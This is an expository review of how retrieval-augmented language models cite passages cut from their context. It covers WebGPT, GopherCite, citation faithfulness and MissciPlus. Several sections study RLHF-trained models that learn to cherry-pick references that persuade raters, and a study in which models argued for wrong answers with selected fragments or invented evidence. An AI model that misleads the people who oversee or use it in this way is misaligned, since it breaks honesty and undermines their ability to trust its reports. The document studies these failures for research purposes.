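# Selective retrieval of out-of-context sources by language models

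## How a retrieved passage can lose its meaning

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from a collection of texts. A search program fetches passages from the collection and places them in the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

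A reader can use a citation to check a model's answer only if the cited passage means the same thing alone as it does in its document. But the sentence before the passage may attribute its claim to an opponent, or the sentence after may limit it to children under five. Such a passage seems to support a claim only because the surrounding text is missing. This raises the questions of whether language models that search choose such passages and whether they can recognise them.

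Quoting out of context is much older than computers. Theologians use the word prooftexting for backing a doctrine with a verse that, read in its chapter, does not support it. Scholars of journalism use contextomy for quoting a speaker without the surrounding context, so that the meaning changes. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, tried to detect this automatically in Korean news. In one of their examples, the headline quoted a financial expert as saying "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon", but in the article the expert had only warned that the country might end up like Greece if it neglected its fiscal health. Two journalism students labelled 1,600 articles and judged that 814 of the headline quotes had changed the meaning. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines missed cases and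 false alarms, and 1 is perfect), only slightly above the 0.754 of a standard language model trained on the same labels. The researchers left out every article whose headline repeated the speaker word for word, since simple string matching can find those. Exact quotes are the hard case in RAG, because the system usually copies the passage exactly and leaves out only its surroundings.

### From document to citation

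Most documents are too long for a RAG system to search and read as single units, so a program splits each one into passages, or chunks, before anyone asks a question. The simplest method uses a window of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), with some overlap between neighbours. Tang and colleagues note that such a window cuts text "mid-thought". *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), which uses a default length of 256, explains that short passages are easier to find but may lack context, while long ones bring in irrelevant material and slow the system down.

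Next the program indexes the passages, usually by computing an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Because the program conventionally splits the document before computing embeddings, a passage's embedding doesn't reflect the chapter heading or the preceding paragraph. Engineers can restore some of this context, for instance by adding a generated header that describes where the passage fits in its document. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats such headers as current industry practice.

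A retriever scores passages against a question by matching words or comparing embeddings, then returns a shortlist. Often a second model, the reranker, scores each shortlisted passage together with the question and reorders the list. Both steps leave the text of the passages unchanged, so any context lost when the document was split is still missing. *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a query for a company's operating income in a particular fiscal year. The figure is in a table, but the company and the year are in the heading above it. If the heading ends up in a different passage, the search may return a similar table for the wrong company, and a reranker that has only the table cannot correct the mistake.

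Some systems also shorten the passages before giving them to the model, either by dropping sentences that seem unhelpful for the question or by summarizing. This can remove a qualifying clause that survived the splitting.

The model receives only the passages that remain after selection, which can be very little text. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used a typical setup. They split Wikipedia pages into 100-token passages and put the page title in front of each. For every question, they took the 30 best matches by shared words, reranked them, and gave the top five to Command R+, which Cohere trained to work with retrieved text. The model therefore answered from about 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, plus five page titles.

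The citation itself can come about in several ways. Some systems write the answer first and then search for evidence. Others write the answer from retrieved passages but find the citations in a separate, second search. A third design has the model produce answer and citations together. GopherCite, an early citing system from DeepMind, belongs to this last design, and Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, set out its order of writing as a formula:

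P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The model writes the answer and then picks a quote that fits it. The documents may still have influenced the answer, since they were in the input while the model was writing it. The user then receives a short quote, which leaves out even more of the source.

In newer systems, the model itself decides whether to search, how to word the query and when to stop. Tang and colleagues call this agentic RAG. An agent with a tool for opening whole documents could recover the missing text, but the basic loop of searching and answering doesn't require it, so that choice is left to the agent.

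### What the missing text carried

Suppose a first-aid page has the line "Hold the person down" under the heading "What to avoid". Without the heading, the line becomes an instruction to do the harmful thing. *First Aid for Seizures*, a page from the CDC, the American public health agency, has that heading, but the bullet beneath it reads "Don't hold the person down", so any passage that includes the whole bullet keeps the negation. Whether a retrieved passage keeps its meaning can therefore depend on how the page happened to be worded.

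A retrieved passage can lose its attribution when its author reports a view in order to discuss or reject it. In 2024 Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been president of the United States. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, named Barack Obama and cited a chapter in an academic book. According to The Independent's *Cats on the moon?*, the chapter only referred to the false theory. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* gives the chapter's title, a question about whether Obama was America's first Muslim president. The case looks like a lost attribution, but a system that had the whole chapter and misread it would have produced the same summary.

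A retrieved passage can just as easily lose the conditions or population it applies to. A normal range that is correct for one group can mislead someone outside it. In January 2026 The Independent reported that Google had removed an AI Overview on the normal range for liver blood tests after the Guardian found that it did not account for a patient's sex, age, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that severely unwell people might believe their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

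Hou and Chen's table shows how a date can be lost. A retraction notice can be lost in a similar way. If a journal retracts a drug trial and puts the notice at the top of the article's web page, a passage taken from the results section further down still reports that the drug worked.

Finally, a retrieved passage can lose its genre, and satire is the clearest example. Fast Company Middle East traced two AI Overview errors from 2024, advice to eat rocks and to put glue on pizza, to an article in the satirical Onion and an old Reddit post. GopherCite made similar-looking mistakes. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's advertising slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page on the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Human raters marked both answers as plausible and supported,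 even though the first quote included the word "slogan" and the second was headed with the novel's title. Menick and colleagues write that the raters' comments suggest they could see the claims were not true, and that the training data did not deal with such edge cases. A false claim can therefore pass as supported even when the quote includes the context that shows how to read it. Both questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around misleading questions, on which raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

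### Support in isolation and support in context

A little notation keeps these cases apart. Let *s* be a claim, *p* a passage and *d* the document that contains *p*.

- *p* supports *s* in isolation if a careful reader who has only *p* would take *s* as established.
- *p* supports *s* in context if the same reader, after reading *p* within the whole of *d*, would still take *p* as establishing *s*.

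A decontextualised source is a passage that supports *s* in isolation and fails to support it in context.

Under the definition, whether a passage is a decontextualised source depends on the claim it is used to support. A sentence from the chapter on Obama may be a decontextualised source for "Obama is a Muslim" but a good source for "some people have called Obama a Muslim". Even when read in context, a passage can support a false claim, because the document itself may be wrong.

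The opposite failure, losing good evidence, also happens. Hou and Chen's table supports the claim about operating income only when read with the heading, so a system that separates the two loses that support. This makes search less useful but does not by itself mislead anyone.

The definition is less clear about where *d* ends and what a "careful reader" already knows. A retraction notice on the article's own page is part of the document, but a later study with the opposite result is not, so leaving that study out is a different fault. As for the reader, Menick and colleagues told their raters to count an answer as supported only if the evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, without any extra information. That is close to support in isolation, except that the raters could also use the document's title.

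### Three faults that occur separately

People who complain that an AI system "cherry-picks its sources" may mean any of three things. The system may have taken a passage out of context. It may have left out counter-evidence it could have retrieved, even though every passage it cites holds in context. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing until one learns that several others failed to replicate it. Or the system may have settled on its answer first and attached a source afterwards, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

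An invented example shows that each can happen alone. A user asks whether Norvane, a fertiliser, raises wheat yields. The collection holds three relevant documents: a sound trial that found higher yields, another that found no difference, and a review. The review contains the sentence "Norvane raises wheat yields by a tenth", but the line before attributes this claim to the manufacturer, and the next line rejects it. In every row below, the system answers that Norvane raises yields.

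| What the system does | Decontextualised source? | One-sided selection? | Post-rationalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases its answer on the review's sentence, cut from its paragraph, and also reports the trial that found no difference | Yes | No | No |
| Reads both trials, bases its answer on the favourable one and omits the other | No | Yes | No |
| Takes its answer from training, then cites the favourable trial and also reports the other | No | No | Yes |
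| Takes its answer from training, searches for agreement, cites the review's sentence and omits the unfavourable trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving the system the whole review would expose the problem in the first row but change nothing in the second or third. The third row differs from the others because a reader who checked every citation would find nothing wrong. That reader would still be misled into thinking that the answer was based on the trial and would have been different if the trial had come out differently.

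### Correctness, faithfulness and automatic scoring

Wallat and colleagues distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness, which earlier work often conflated. A citation is correct if the cited text supports the statement. It is faithful if the cited document was also among those retrieved and helped cause the model to produce the statement.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" from its training may cite the first document because it agrees with the answer, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the second because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation is neither correct nor faithful. A model that drew its answer from the first document would produce the same text as one that cited it only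 because it agreed, so readers can't tell from the output alone whether the citation is faithful.

Experimenters have to change the input to test whether a citation is faithful. If it is, altering the relevant information in the cited document should change either the answer or what the model bases it on. Adding irrelevant documents should also not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. The planting test relies on this second condition. It adds words from the answer to a passage the model did not cite and checks whether the citation moves there.

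Correctness is easier to measure, and researchers often do so with an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text implies another (a task called natural language inference, or NLI). The classifier judges whether the cited passage implies the statement, and researchers average its verdicts into scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of statements with a correct citation. Wallat and colleagues found these averages easy to distort. In one of their examples, a language model attached three citations to the title of a novel, which the user had already given in the question, and none to the fact the user had asked for. Statements can also be too short to judge on their own. For example, a citation attached only to the word "tallest" can't be checked without the rest of the sentence.

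Entailment classifiers have a more basic limit with decontextualised sources, because a classifier assesses only the text it receives. If that text is a 100-token passage, a high score means that the passage supports the claim in isolation, whatever the rest of the document contains. The review's sentence about Norvane would pass easily. It would also count as a faithful citation in the first row of the table, since the model did base its answer on it. A citation can therefore score perfectly on both correctness and faithfulness when measured against the passage, even if the full document contradicts the claim.

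### Choosing and recognising

To tell whether a model chooses decontextualised sources, we need to compare what it cited with what it could have cited. If the retriever returned only the review's sentence, the model had nothing better to cite. Its citation is evidence about its choices when it also had access to passages that hold up in context, or when it wrote the queries and decided which documents to open. "Choose" here doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

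Researchers can test whether models recognise such sources in two ways, one harder than the other. In the easier test, the model receives the claim, the passage and the whole document, and judges whether the passage still supports the claim in context. In the harder test, it receives only the claim and the passage, and has to notice that something may be missing. Some passages give no sign of this. For example, "Hold the person down" looks complete, and a model would doubt it only if it had medical knowledge from outside the passage.

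The two answers can differ. A model may recognise the problem whenever someone asks about it but still cite the passage in ordinary use, when nobody asks. A model with excellent judgement could also reasonably cite the sentence about Norvane if the system never gave it the rest of the review.

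## Why searching a large corpus can yield misleading support

Developers train citing systems on human ratings, and the raters usually see an answer and its quoted passages, not everything the model read. A model can therefore get a high rating with a convincing passage that misrepresents the evidence, or even the document it came from, unless the rater notices. In *WebGPT*, a paper on an early web-browsing model from OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that will convince raters, even when those references misrepresent the evidence. A large collection makes the problem worse because it gives the model more passages to pick from.

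### How WebGPT's reward favours convincing references

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-only browser. At each step it issues one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting an extract from the current page. The browser saves each extract with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer using only the question and the saved extracts. It can no longer see the text around each extract, even if it read that text while browsing.

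OpenAI then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. A labeller read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were and marked how well they supported each claim. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Labellers didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Finally, the labeller said which answer was more useful overall.

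Training used only that last verdict, which a separate reward model learned to predict from the question, the answer and the references. A one-point lead in its score means labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The final reward didn't include the separate ratings of trustworthiness and support, which could have penalised a weak reference directly.

The best version of WebGPT browsed and answered each question 64 times, then kept the answer that ranked highest on this score. People preferred the chosen answers to those from single attempts 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this works partly because 64 attempts visit many more websites, and the system can compare the results with hindsight. But the same procedure would also select the one attempt that found an unusually persuasive extract, because each answer is scored without considering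 what the other 63 attempts found.

They did check for one related problem, which is that heavy selection can exploit quirks of the reward model. They trained a second "validation" reward model on separate comparisons and estimated the quality of the selected answer as

R(n) = E[ R_val(a*) ], where a* is the answer with the highest R_train among n attempts.

R_train is the score used to choose among attempts, and R_val is the score from the validation model. The estimate predicted human preferences well up to 64 attempts, though it was expected to become too optimistic at some larger number. The validation model can catch a quirk that only one reward model has, but not a misleading extract that labellers find convincing, because both reward models learned from labellers' verdicts and both scores would rise.

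Nakano and colleagues still defend references. They argue that it is very hard to judge whether a technical or vague claim is true, but much easier to judge whether a set of sources supports it. It is also easier to write clear instructions for the second task, so labellers agree more often and their ratings are less noisy. Labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, but that figure comes from answers with references, so it can't show how much the references helped. Replacing a noisy judgement of truth with a less noisy judgement of support seems reasonable as long as the two usually match.

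### The question-stance test

As an early sign of cherry-picking, Nakano and colleagues point to WebGPT's tendency to accept whatever a question assumes. To examine this they chose 10 conspiracy theories and 10 common misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing these were "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" They put the questions to three sizes of WebGPT. (The paper gives the total as 60 questions, although its printed list has 21 topics.)

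The researchers fact-checked the answers and marked one as inaccurate if they couldn't easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. At all three model sizes, affirming questions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones. The researchers also recorded whether each answer affirmed or refuted the belief. All three models refuted the beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. The stance of the question had no clear effect on it.

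Nakano and colleagues call the accuracy result suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. Each model answered only about 20 questions of each kind. If half the answers of each kind were inaccurate, the standard error on the difference between two kinds would be about 16 percentage points. The questions also differ in difficulty, since a question about the date of the moon landing is easier to answer accurately than one asking why the government faked it. The researchers scored the answers, not the choice of references, so a model that quoted fairly but accepted the question's premise could have produced the same pattern. Experiments that give current search agents a wrong hypothesis test for selective retrieval more directly.

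A second small test shows that a model can give one-sided answers without being optimized for a reward. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from a version of WebGPT fine-tuned only on human demonstrations, with no reward model selecting its answers. Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on a specific, named culture other than American. Nakano and colleagues suggest the model's assumptions may have come from the pre-training text, the search data, the contractors or the research team.

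### GopherCite and the exact quote

DeepMind's GopherCite writes its claim, the document's title and a quote in a fixed format, and the program allows only quotes that exactly match text in the retrieved document. Even without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training. The constraint guarantees the wording, but the model can still leave out necessary context by starting a quote one sentence too late.

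Like WebGPT, GopherCite learned from human comparisons, about 33,000 of them. Its reward model received the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the document. Menick and colleagues chose these inputs to match what a human user sees. They therefore trained the reward model to recognise support in isolation, as defined earlier.

On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported when the reward model picked the best of 64 candidates. When the model generated only one answer per question, the figure was 50.4%. Reference answers with evidence chosen by human annotators reached 83.5%. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the best version of GopherCite reached 67%. Picking from many candidates produced more convincing pairs of answer and quote, but raters judged support from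 the quote and the page title, so these figures don't show how many of the extra successes would still have counted as supported if raters had read the whole page.

GopherCite can also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score for the best candidate falls below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to about 90% on the Google questions and 80% on the Reddit ones. The threshold helps filter out quotes that look weak, but a quote that looks strong only because its context is missing would still pass.

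Another difficulty is that a truthful answer may have nothing to quote. Raters accepted the "wings" answer about Red Bull as supported although it was false. Menick and colleagues explain that a truthful answer lacks a quote if no page in the search results states that Red Bull cannot make people grow wings. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because writers have published articles debunking it. Across TruthfulQA, a test of misleading questions, raters found 22.4% of GopherCite's answers truthful, against 31.0% for Gopher, the model it was built from, without quotes. Gopher gave more uninformative answers, which can count as truthful, so the share of answers both truthful and informative was nearly the same. Still, requiring a quote had not made the system more truthful. *GopherCite*, the post by Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) announcing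 the system, suggested letting the model ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement. That might help with slogans and novels, but not with a qualifying sentence that neither the user nor the reward model sees.

### Whether people reward misleading support

The incentive exists only if people approve of misleading support often enough for training to reinforce it. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from *Search Arena*, a website where users compared answers from two anonymous search models. They analysed about 12,000 votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how strongly each feature of an answer is associated with winning. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.29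 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones, so users seemed to like both about equally.

Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a correlation, so answers with many citations may have had other qualities that users liked. Search Arena's users were also ordinary visitors, while OpenAI gave its labellers detailed instructions and had them read the references. The study is therefore probably more relevant to products trained on users' votes than to WebGPT.

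A more direct experiment has serious problems. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method behind WebGPT and GopherCite. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. After training, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The models hardly became more accurate. Some arguments for wrong answers used cherry-picked fragments of the passage, and others invented evidence.

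*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a later critique in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the reward models never saw the passage. The model in training saw a version so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly. The critics re-ran one setting with a newer model, the full text for both the reward model and the model in training, and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as it had in the original setup. Missing text therefore mattered a lot, but it can't explain the whole original result. The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates some incentive to mislead.

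GopherCite's reward model also judged answers without the full source, a deliberate choice close to what the critics treat as a bug. But GopherCite at least had the documents available when it answered, and its quotes had to be real. This suggests that the incentive depends heavily on what the judge has access to. If the judge has the source and the model can find the right answer, answering correctly is often the easiest way to get a high score.

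### The arithmetic of search

For a model to find misleading support, the collection must also contain misleading passages. The following calculation, which uses invented rates, shows how their number grows with the size of the collection. It assumes that a randomly chosen passage seems to support a given true claim with probability 0.01 and a given false claim with probability 0.001. It also assumes that passages are independent, so finding support in one doesn't change the probability of finding it in another.

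If each passage seems to support a claim with probability e, the chance that none of n passages does is (1 − e)^n. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n

The last column below gives the probability that a claim is true once the system has found a supporting passage, assuming the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand.

| Passages searched (n) | At least one hit, true claim | At least one hit, false claim | Ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
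|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 9.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.7 | 87% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 50% |

A supporting passage is good evidence if the system searched only five passages, but almost no evidence if it searched 10,000, because a thorough search of that many will find support for nearly any claim. The passages are no less reliable in the larger corpus, but the user sees one that supports the claim without learning how many did not. The same problem arises in statistics when researchers test many hypotheses and publish only the one that worked.

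Failing to find support becomes more informative as the search grows. In a search of 1,000 passages, the chance of finding no supporting passages is about 1 in 23,000 for a true claim and 37% for a false one. Under these assumptions, an honest report of finding no support after a long search is strong evidence against a claim.

Reporting how many passages agree also restores most of the lost information. Among 1,000 passages, 10 are expected to support the true claim and 1 to support the false claim. A reader who accepted claims with at least four supporting passages would wrongly accept a false claim about 2% of the time and wrongly reject a true one about 1% of the time. But the count means little unless the reader also knows how many passages were searched, since a false claim is also expected to have 10 supporting passages among 10,000.

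An agent that stops at the first supporting passage doesn't learn how many there are. It could still report how many passages it searched to find one, which averages 100 for the true claim and 1,000 for the false one.

### Where independence fails

Real passages aren't independent, because websites copy press releases and several passages may come from one article. Nakano and colleagues print a sample answer in which WebGPT explains why people consider some words bad. Three of its five references are extracts from the same page on a radio station's website.

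Suppose the 1,000 passages consist of 100 groups, each containing ten copies of the same text. The false claim then has only a 9.5% chance of at least one hit, as if the collection held 100 passages, so a single hit is stronger evidence than the table suggests. But the number of hits becomes much less reliable as evidence. When the false claim gets a hit, it gets ten at once, the number expected for a true claim. With independent passages, the false claim would get ten or more hits about once in ten million searches. A system that reports agreement therefore has to count separate origins, which is much harder than counting pages.

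Assuming fixed rates is a bigger simplification, because more pages may repeat a popular myth than state the truth. For example, the slogan that Red Bull gives you wings is easy to find, but a page denying it may not exist. In such cases the ratio can fall below one, and both a single hit and a high count would favour the false claim.

It is also unclear what n should be for a real system. A retriever that returns five passages does not draw them at random. If the query contains the claim, the retriever tends to favour passages that repeat it. Five well-matched passages from a million are therefore much more heavily selected than under the assumptions in the first row of the table. But a good retriever may also return a passage that rejects the claim, because the rejection uses the same words. How misleading the top five are depends on the wording of the query and on what people have written,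 and the formula includes neither.

### Better sources and better readers of context

Ranking by source quality would help to the extent that it removes a larger share of the support for false claims than for true ones. Suppose it cuts the false claim's rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 and leaves the true claim's rate unchanged. The ratio at 1,000 passages then rises from 1.6 to 10.5. But it falls back to 1.6 at 10,000 passages, so a collection about ten times larger makes a single hit as uninformative as it was without the ranking.

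In practice, it is hard to rank sources by quality. WebGPT relied on Bing's filtering and on instructions that asked for trustworthy references, and Nakano and colleagues credit both with helping it avoid some common falsehoods. It still sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it replied that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought. Menick and colleagues reject using a list of approved sources because even Wikipedia has errors and biases and no list would cover every claim of interest. A strict list could also remove the only page that supports an unusual true claim, which would lower the rate of finding support for true claims as well.

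A model that read each passage in context would remove a different part of the false support, namely passages that seem to support a false claim only when taken out of context. It would not remove hits from documents that are themselves wrong. If out-of-context passages made up half of the false hits and the model identified them all, the false claim's rate would fall to 0.0005 and the ratio at 1,000 passages would rise only from 1.6 to 2.5. Nobody has measured the real share for the web, and it surely varies by subject.

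*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that, given identical search results, models answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions from the search engine's short snippets, without opening any page. Across seven configurations, 6.4% of these snippet-only answers carried citations that the paper classes as unfaithful, compared with 2.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This difference is consistent with the idea that more context prevents bad citations. But the models chose when to open a page and may have skipped it more often on particular kinds of question, so the difference doesn't reliably measure the effect of reading more.

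Neither improvement removes the incentive to choose one side. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers therefore both propose debate, in which models also look for evidence against a claim.

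## Experiments on passages read without their documents

Computational linguists first studied missing context to repair it. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to edit a sentence from a Wikipedia page until it could stand alone. They called this decontextualisation, a term that *Get the gist?* (2023) traces to a paper from 2020. The name is confusing here because a successfully edited sentence keeps its meaning outside its document, making it the opposite of a decontextualised source.

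### Sentences that can stand alone

Choi and colleagues count a rewrite as valid if a reader can interpret it without any context and it is true in the same circumstances as the original sentence was in its document. A rewrite of "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" therefore has to name the Croatian football team and the World Cup. It can lose what the original only implied, for instance that Croatia had never won the tournament.

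Annotators judged that 31% of 11,290 training sentences could stand alone unchanged. Another 60% needed edits, and the other 9% would have needed too many, often because they belonged to a story or relied heavily on the sentences just before them. These shares are probably too favourable for ordinary text, because Choi and colleagues selected sentences so that about 90% would be easy to fix, and a pilot study had shown that news and literary writing were much harder. Even within Wikipedia, annotators had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles than with popular history.

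Some edits replaced a pronoun with a name or completed a partial name. Others explained who someone was, or deleted a phrase such as "for instance" that pointed back to missing text. In about 7% of the 200 examples the researchers analysed by hand, the annotator added a phrase that limits the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". This kind of edit matters most for citations, because it could also restore which population a claim covers or who made it.

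But a sentence can stand alone in this sense and still mislead. "Norvane raises wheat yields by a tenth", from the invented fertiliser review, is understandable without edits. The review rejects this claim in the next sentence, but the formal definition of context covers only earlier sentences, so the rejection wouldn't count. An unexplained "she" or "therefore" would at least have shown the reader that something was missing.

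Claims can also lose their context, because fact-checking programs often split an answer into single facts and look for evidence for each one. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. A program that checks whether "Ann Jansson" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships may confirm it from a page about someone else with the same name. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim harder to verify, because few pages about her mention all of these details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend choosing, among the versions that identify the person, the one that the most documents would fully support.

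The researchers used 812 claims from ChatGPT answers to test how often adding too much detail to a claim changes the result of fact-checking it. After a language model had rewritten the claims to stand alone, they generated evidence articles that supported the original fact but left out one of the added details. An automatic checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of claims under a restrictive rewriting prompt and 13.4% under a looser one. The researchers agreed that the rewrite had added too much in 43.8% of these cases under the restrictive prompt and 72.5% under the looser one, or roughly 2% and 10% of all claims. Their own method first prompts GPT-4 Turbo to identify whether several people share the same name and adds a detail only if it finds that they do, so the method can miss an ambiguity that was absent from the model's training data.

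### Real studies behind false claims

Health misinformation offers a more realistic test, because people often cite real papers for false claims. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, collected 527 articles from HealthFeedback, an organisation that works with scientists to review health claims. Annotators went through 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a misrepresented study. From these they reconstructed 184 arguments, each of which starts from something the study really found and reaches a false conclusion. The structure is

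accurate premise ⇏ claim

accurate premise + faulty premises ⇒ claim

where ⇒ means "supports" and ⇏ means "does not support". People who spread the claim rarely state the faulty premises, so the model has to put each one into words and assign it to one of nine classes of fallacy. The arguments contain 435 such gaps in reasoning, or about 2.4 each.

One argument for the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 relies on a 2005 study of chloroquine. In the study's key experiment, researchers infected laboratory cells with the first SARS virus and then added the drug. Low concentrations halved the infection, and higher ones inhibited it by 90–94%. To get from this result to the claim, a reader has to assume that a drug that works in cell cultures also works in people, that hydroxychloroquine acts like chloroquine, and that the COVID-19 virus behaves like the first SARS virus. Missci labels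 the first assumption a fallacy of composition (treating what is true of a part as true of the whole) and the other two false equivalences.

One of the study's 29 passages contains both the finding and everything needed to spot all three errors. For a specialist, it wouldn't count as a decontextualised source, because the passage itself shows that the claim doesn't follow. Another Missci case fits the definition better. People cited a study for the claim that spike proteins from RNA vaccines can damage blood vessels, although the study concluded that vaccination could protect against such damage. Citing it for the claim requires leaving that conclusion out. Missci labels this a fallacy of exclusion, which is its most common label, though annotators also used it when nothing else fitted.

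Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 the claim, the accurate premise and a short paraphrase of the part of the study that undermined the claim. GPT-4's first answer named an accepted fallacy class for 31.7% of the gaps in the reasoning, compared with 13.1% for random guessing. It got at least one gap right in 57.1% of arguments. When the researchers supplied the faulty premise, GPT-4 named its class correctly up to 77.1% of the time, so working out the unstated premise is much of the difficulty.

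The automatic scores may also be too strict. Human evaluators estimated that 86.7% of GPT-4's premises under its better prompt would plausibly bridge the gap, but only 50.3% also had the right label. The annotators agreed only moderately about labels. A more serious problem is that every claim in Missci is false and the prompt asks for a fallacy, so the test can't show whether a model would notice one without being asked.

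### Finding the passage and the error

The paraphrases made the task easier, because annotators took them from articles that explain to non-experts why the claim is wrong. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a follow-up dataset, MissciPlus, which replaces the paraphrases with passages from the studies. Two biology students compared each paraphrase with passages from the study it described, which produced 114 arguments, 84 of them for testing.

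The first task is to find the passage that the false claim is based on. When GPT-4 ranked the annotated passages, it put a correct one first 74.2% of the time. Random ordering did so 36.0% of the time and the paper's own order 48.0%, which suggests that misleading claims often come from the early parts of a study.

The second task is to search the whole study for passages that undermine the claim. The best embedding model ranked such a passage first 65.2% of the time, compared with 13.6% for random ordering. But it seems to have relied on passages that contained both the basis for the claim and the problem with it, so it could succeed by matching words without detecting the problem.

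In the third task, models received the right passages and had to explain the error. GPT-4 Turbo identified at least one annotated error in at most 50.0% of arguments, down from 61.9% with paraphrases. The weaker models did not benefit from reading more text in one prompt. For example, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 36.1% of arguments when it read the passages in separate prompts and on 20.6% when it read them together.

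Asking models to look for fallacies does not reliably filter out false claims either. In preliminary experiments, models found fallacies in 85–99% of the false claims, but also in 78–99% of a set of true ones.

### Evidence that makes false claims more convincing

MissciPlus also tests models without telling them that an argument is faulty. Glockner and colleagues asked language models whether each claim was true, first from memory and then with the relevant passages from the misrepresented study. A model that read the passages well should have become less likely to accept the claim, or at least no more likely.

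Instead, GPT-4's acceptance rate for the false claims rose from 3.6% to 27.4%. On a separate set of true claims with their own evidence, the rate rose only from 49.7% to 55.0%. Smaller models trained for scientific fact-checking did worse. They scored 82–91% on their training datasets but judged 37–56% of the MissciPlus claims to be supported. Their verdicts hardly changed when the passage the claim relied on also contained the information that undermined it.

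In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and added a condition in which the model read the full study. The table gives the percentage of the 84 false claims that each model accepted. The first two rows come from the 2024 test, which used different prompts. The last four come from the 2026 experiment and show results with a detailed fact-checking prompt wherever the model had evidence.

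| Model | No evidence | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4% | 27% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 18% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 27% | 39% |

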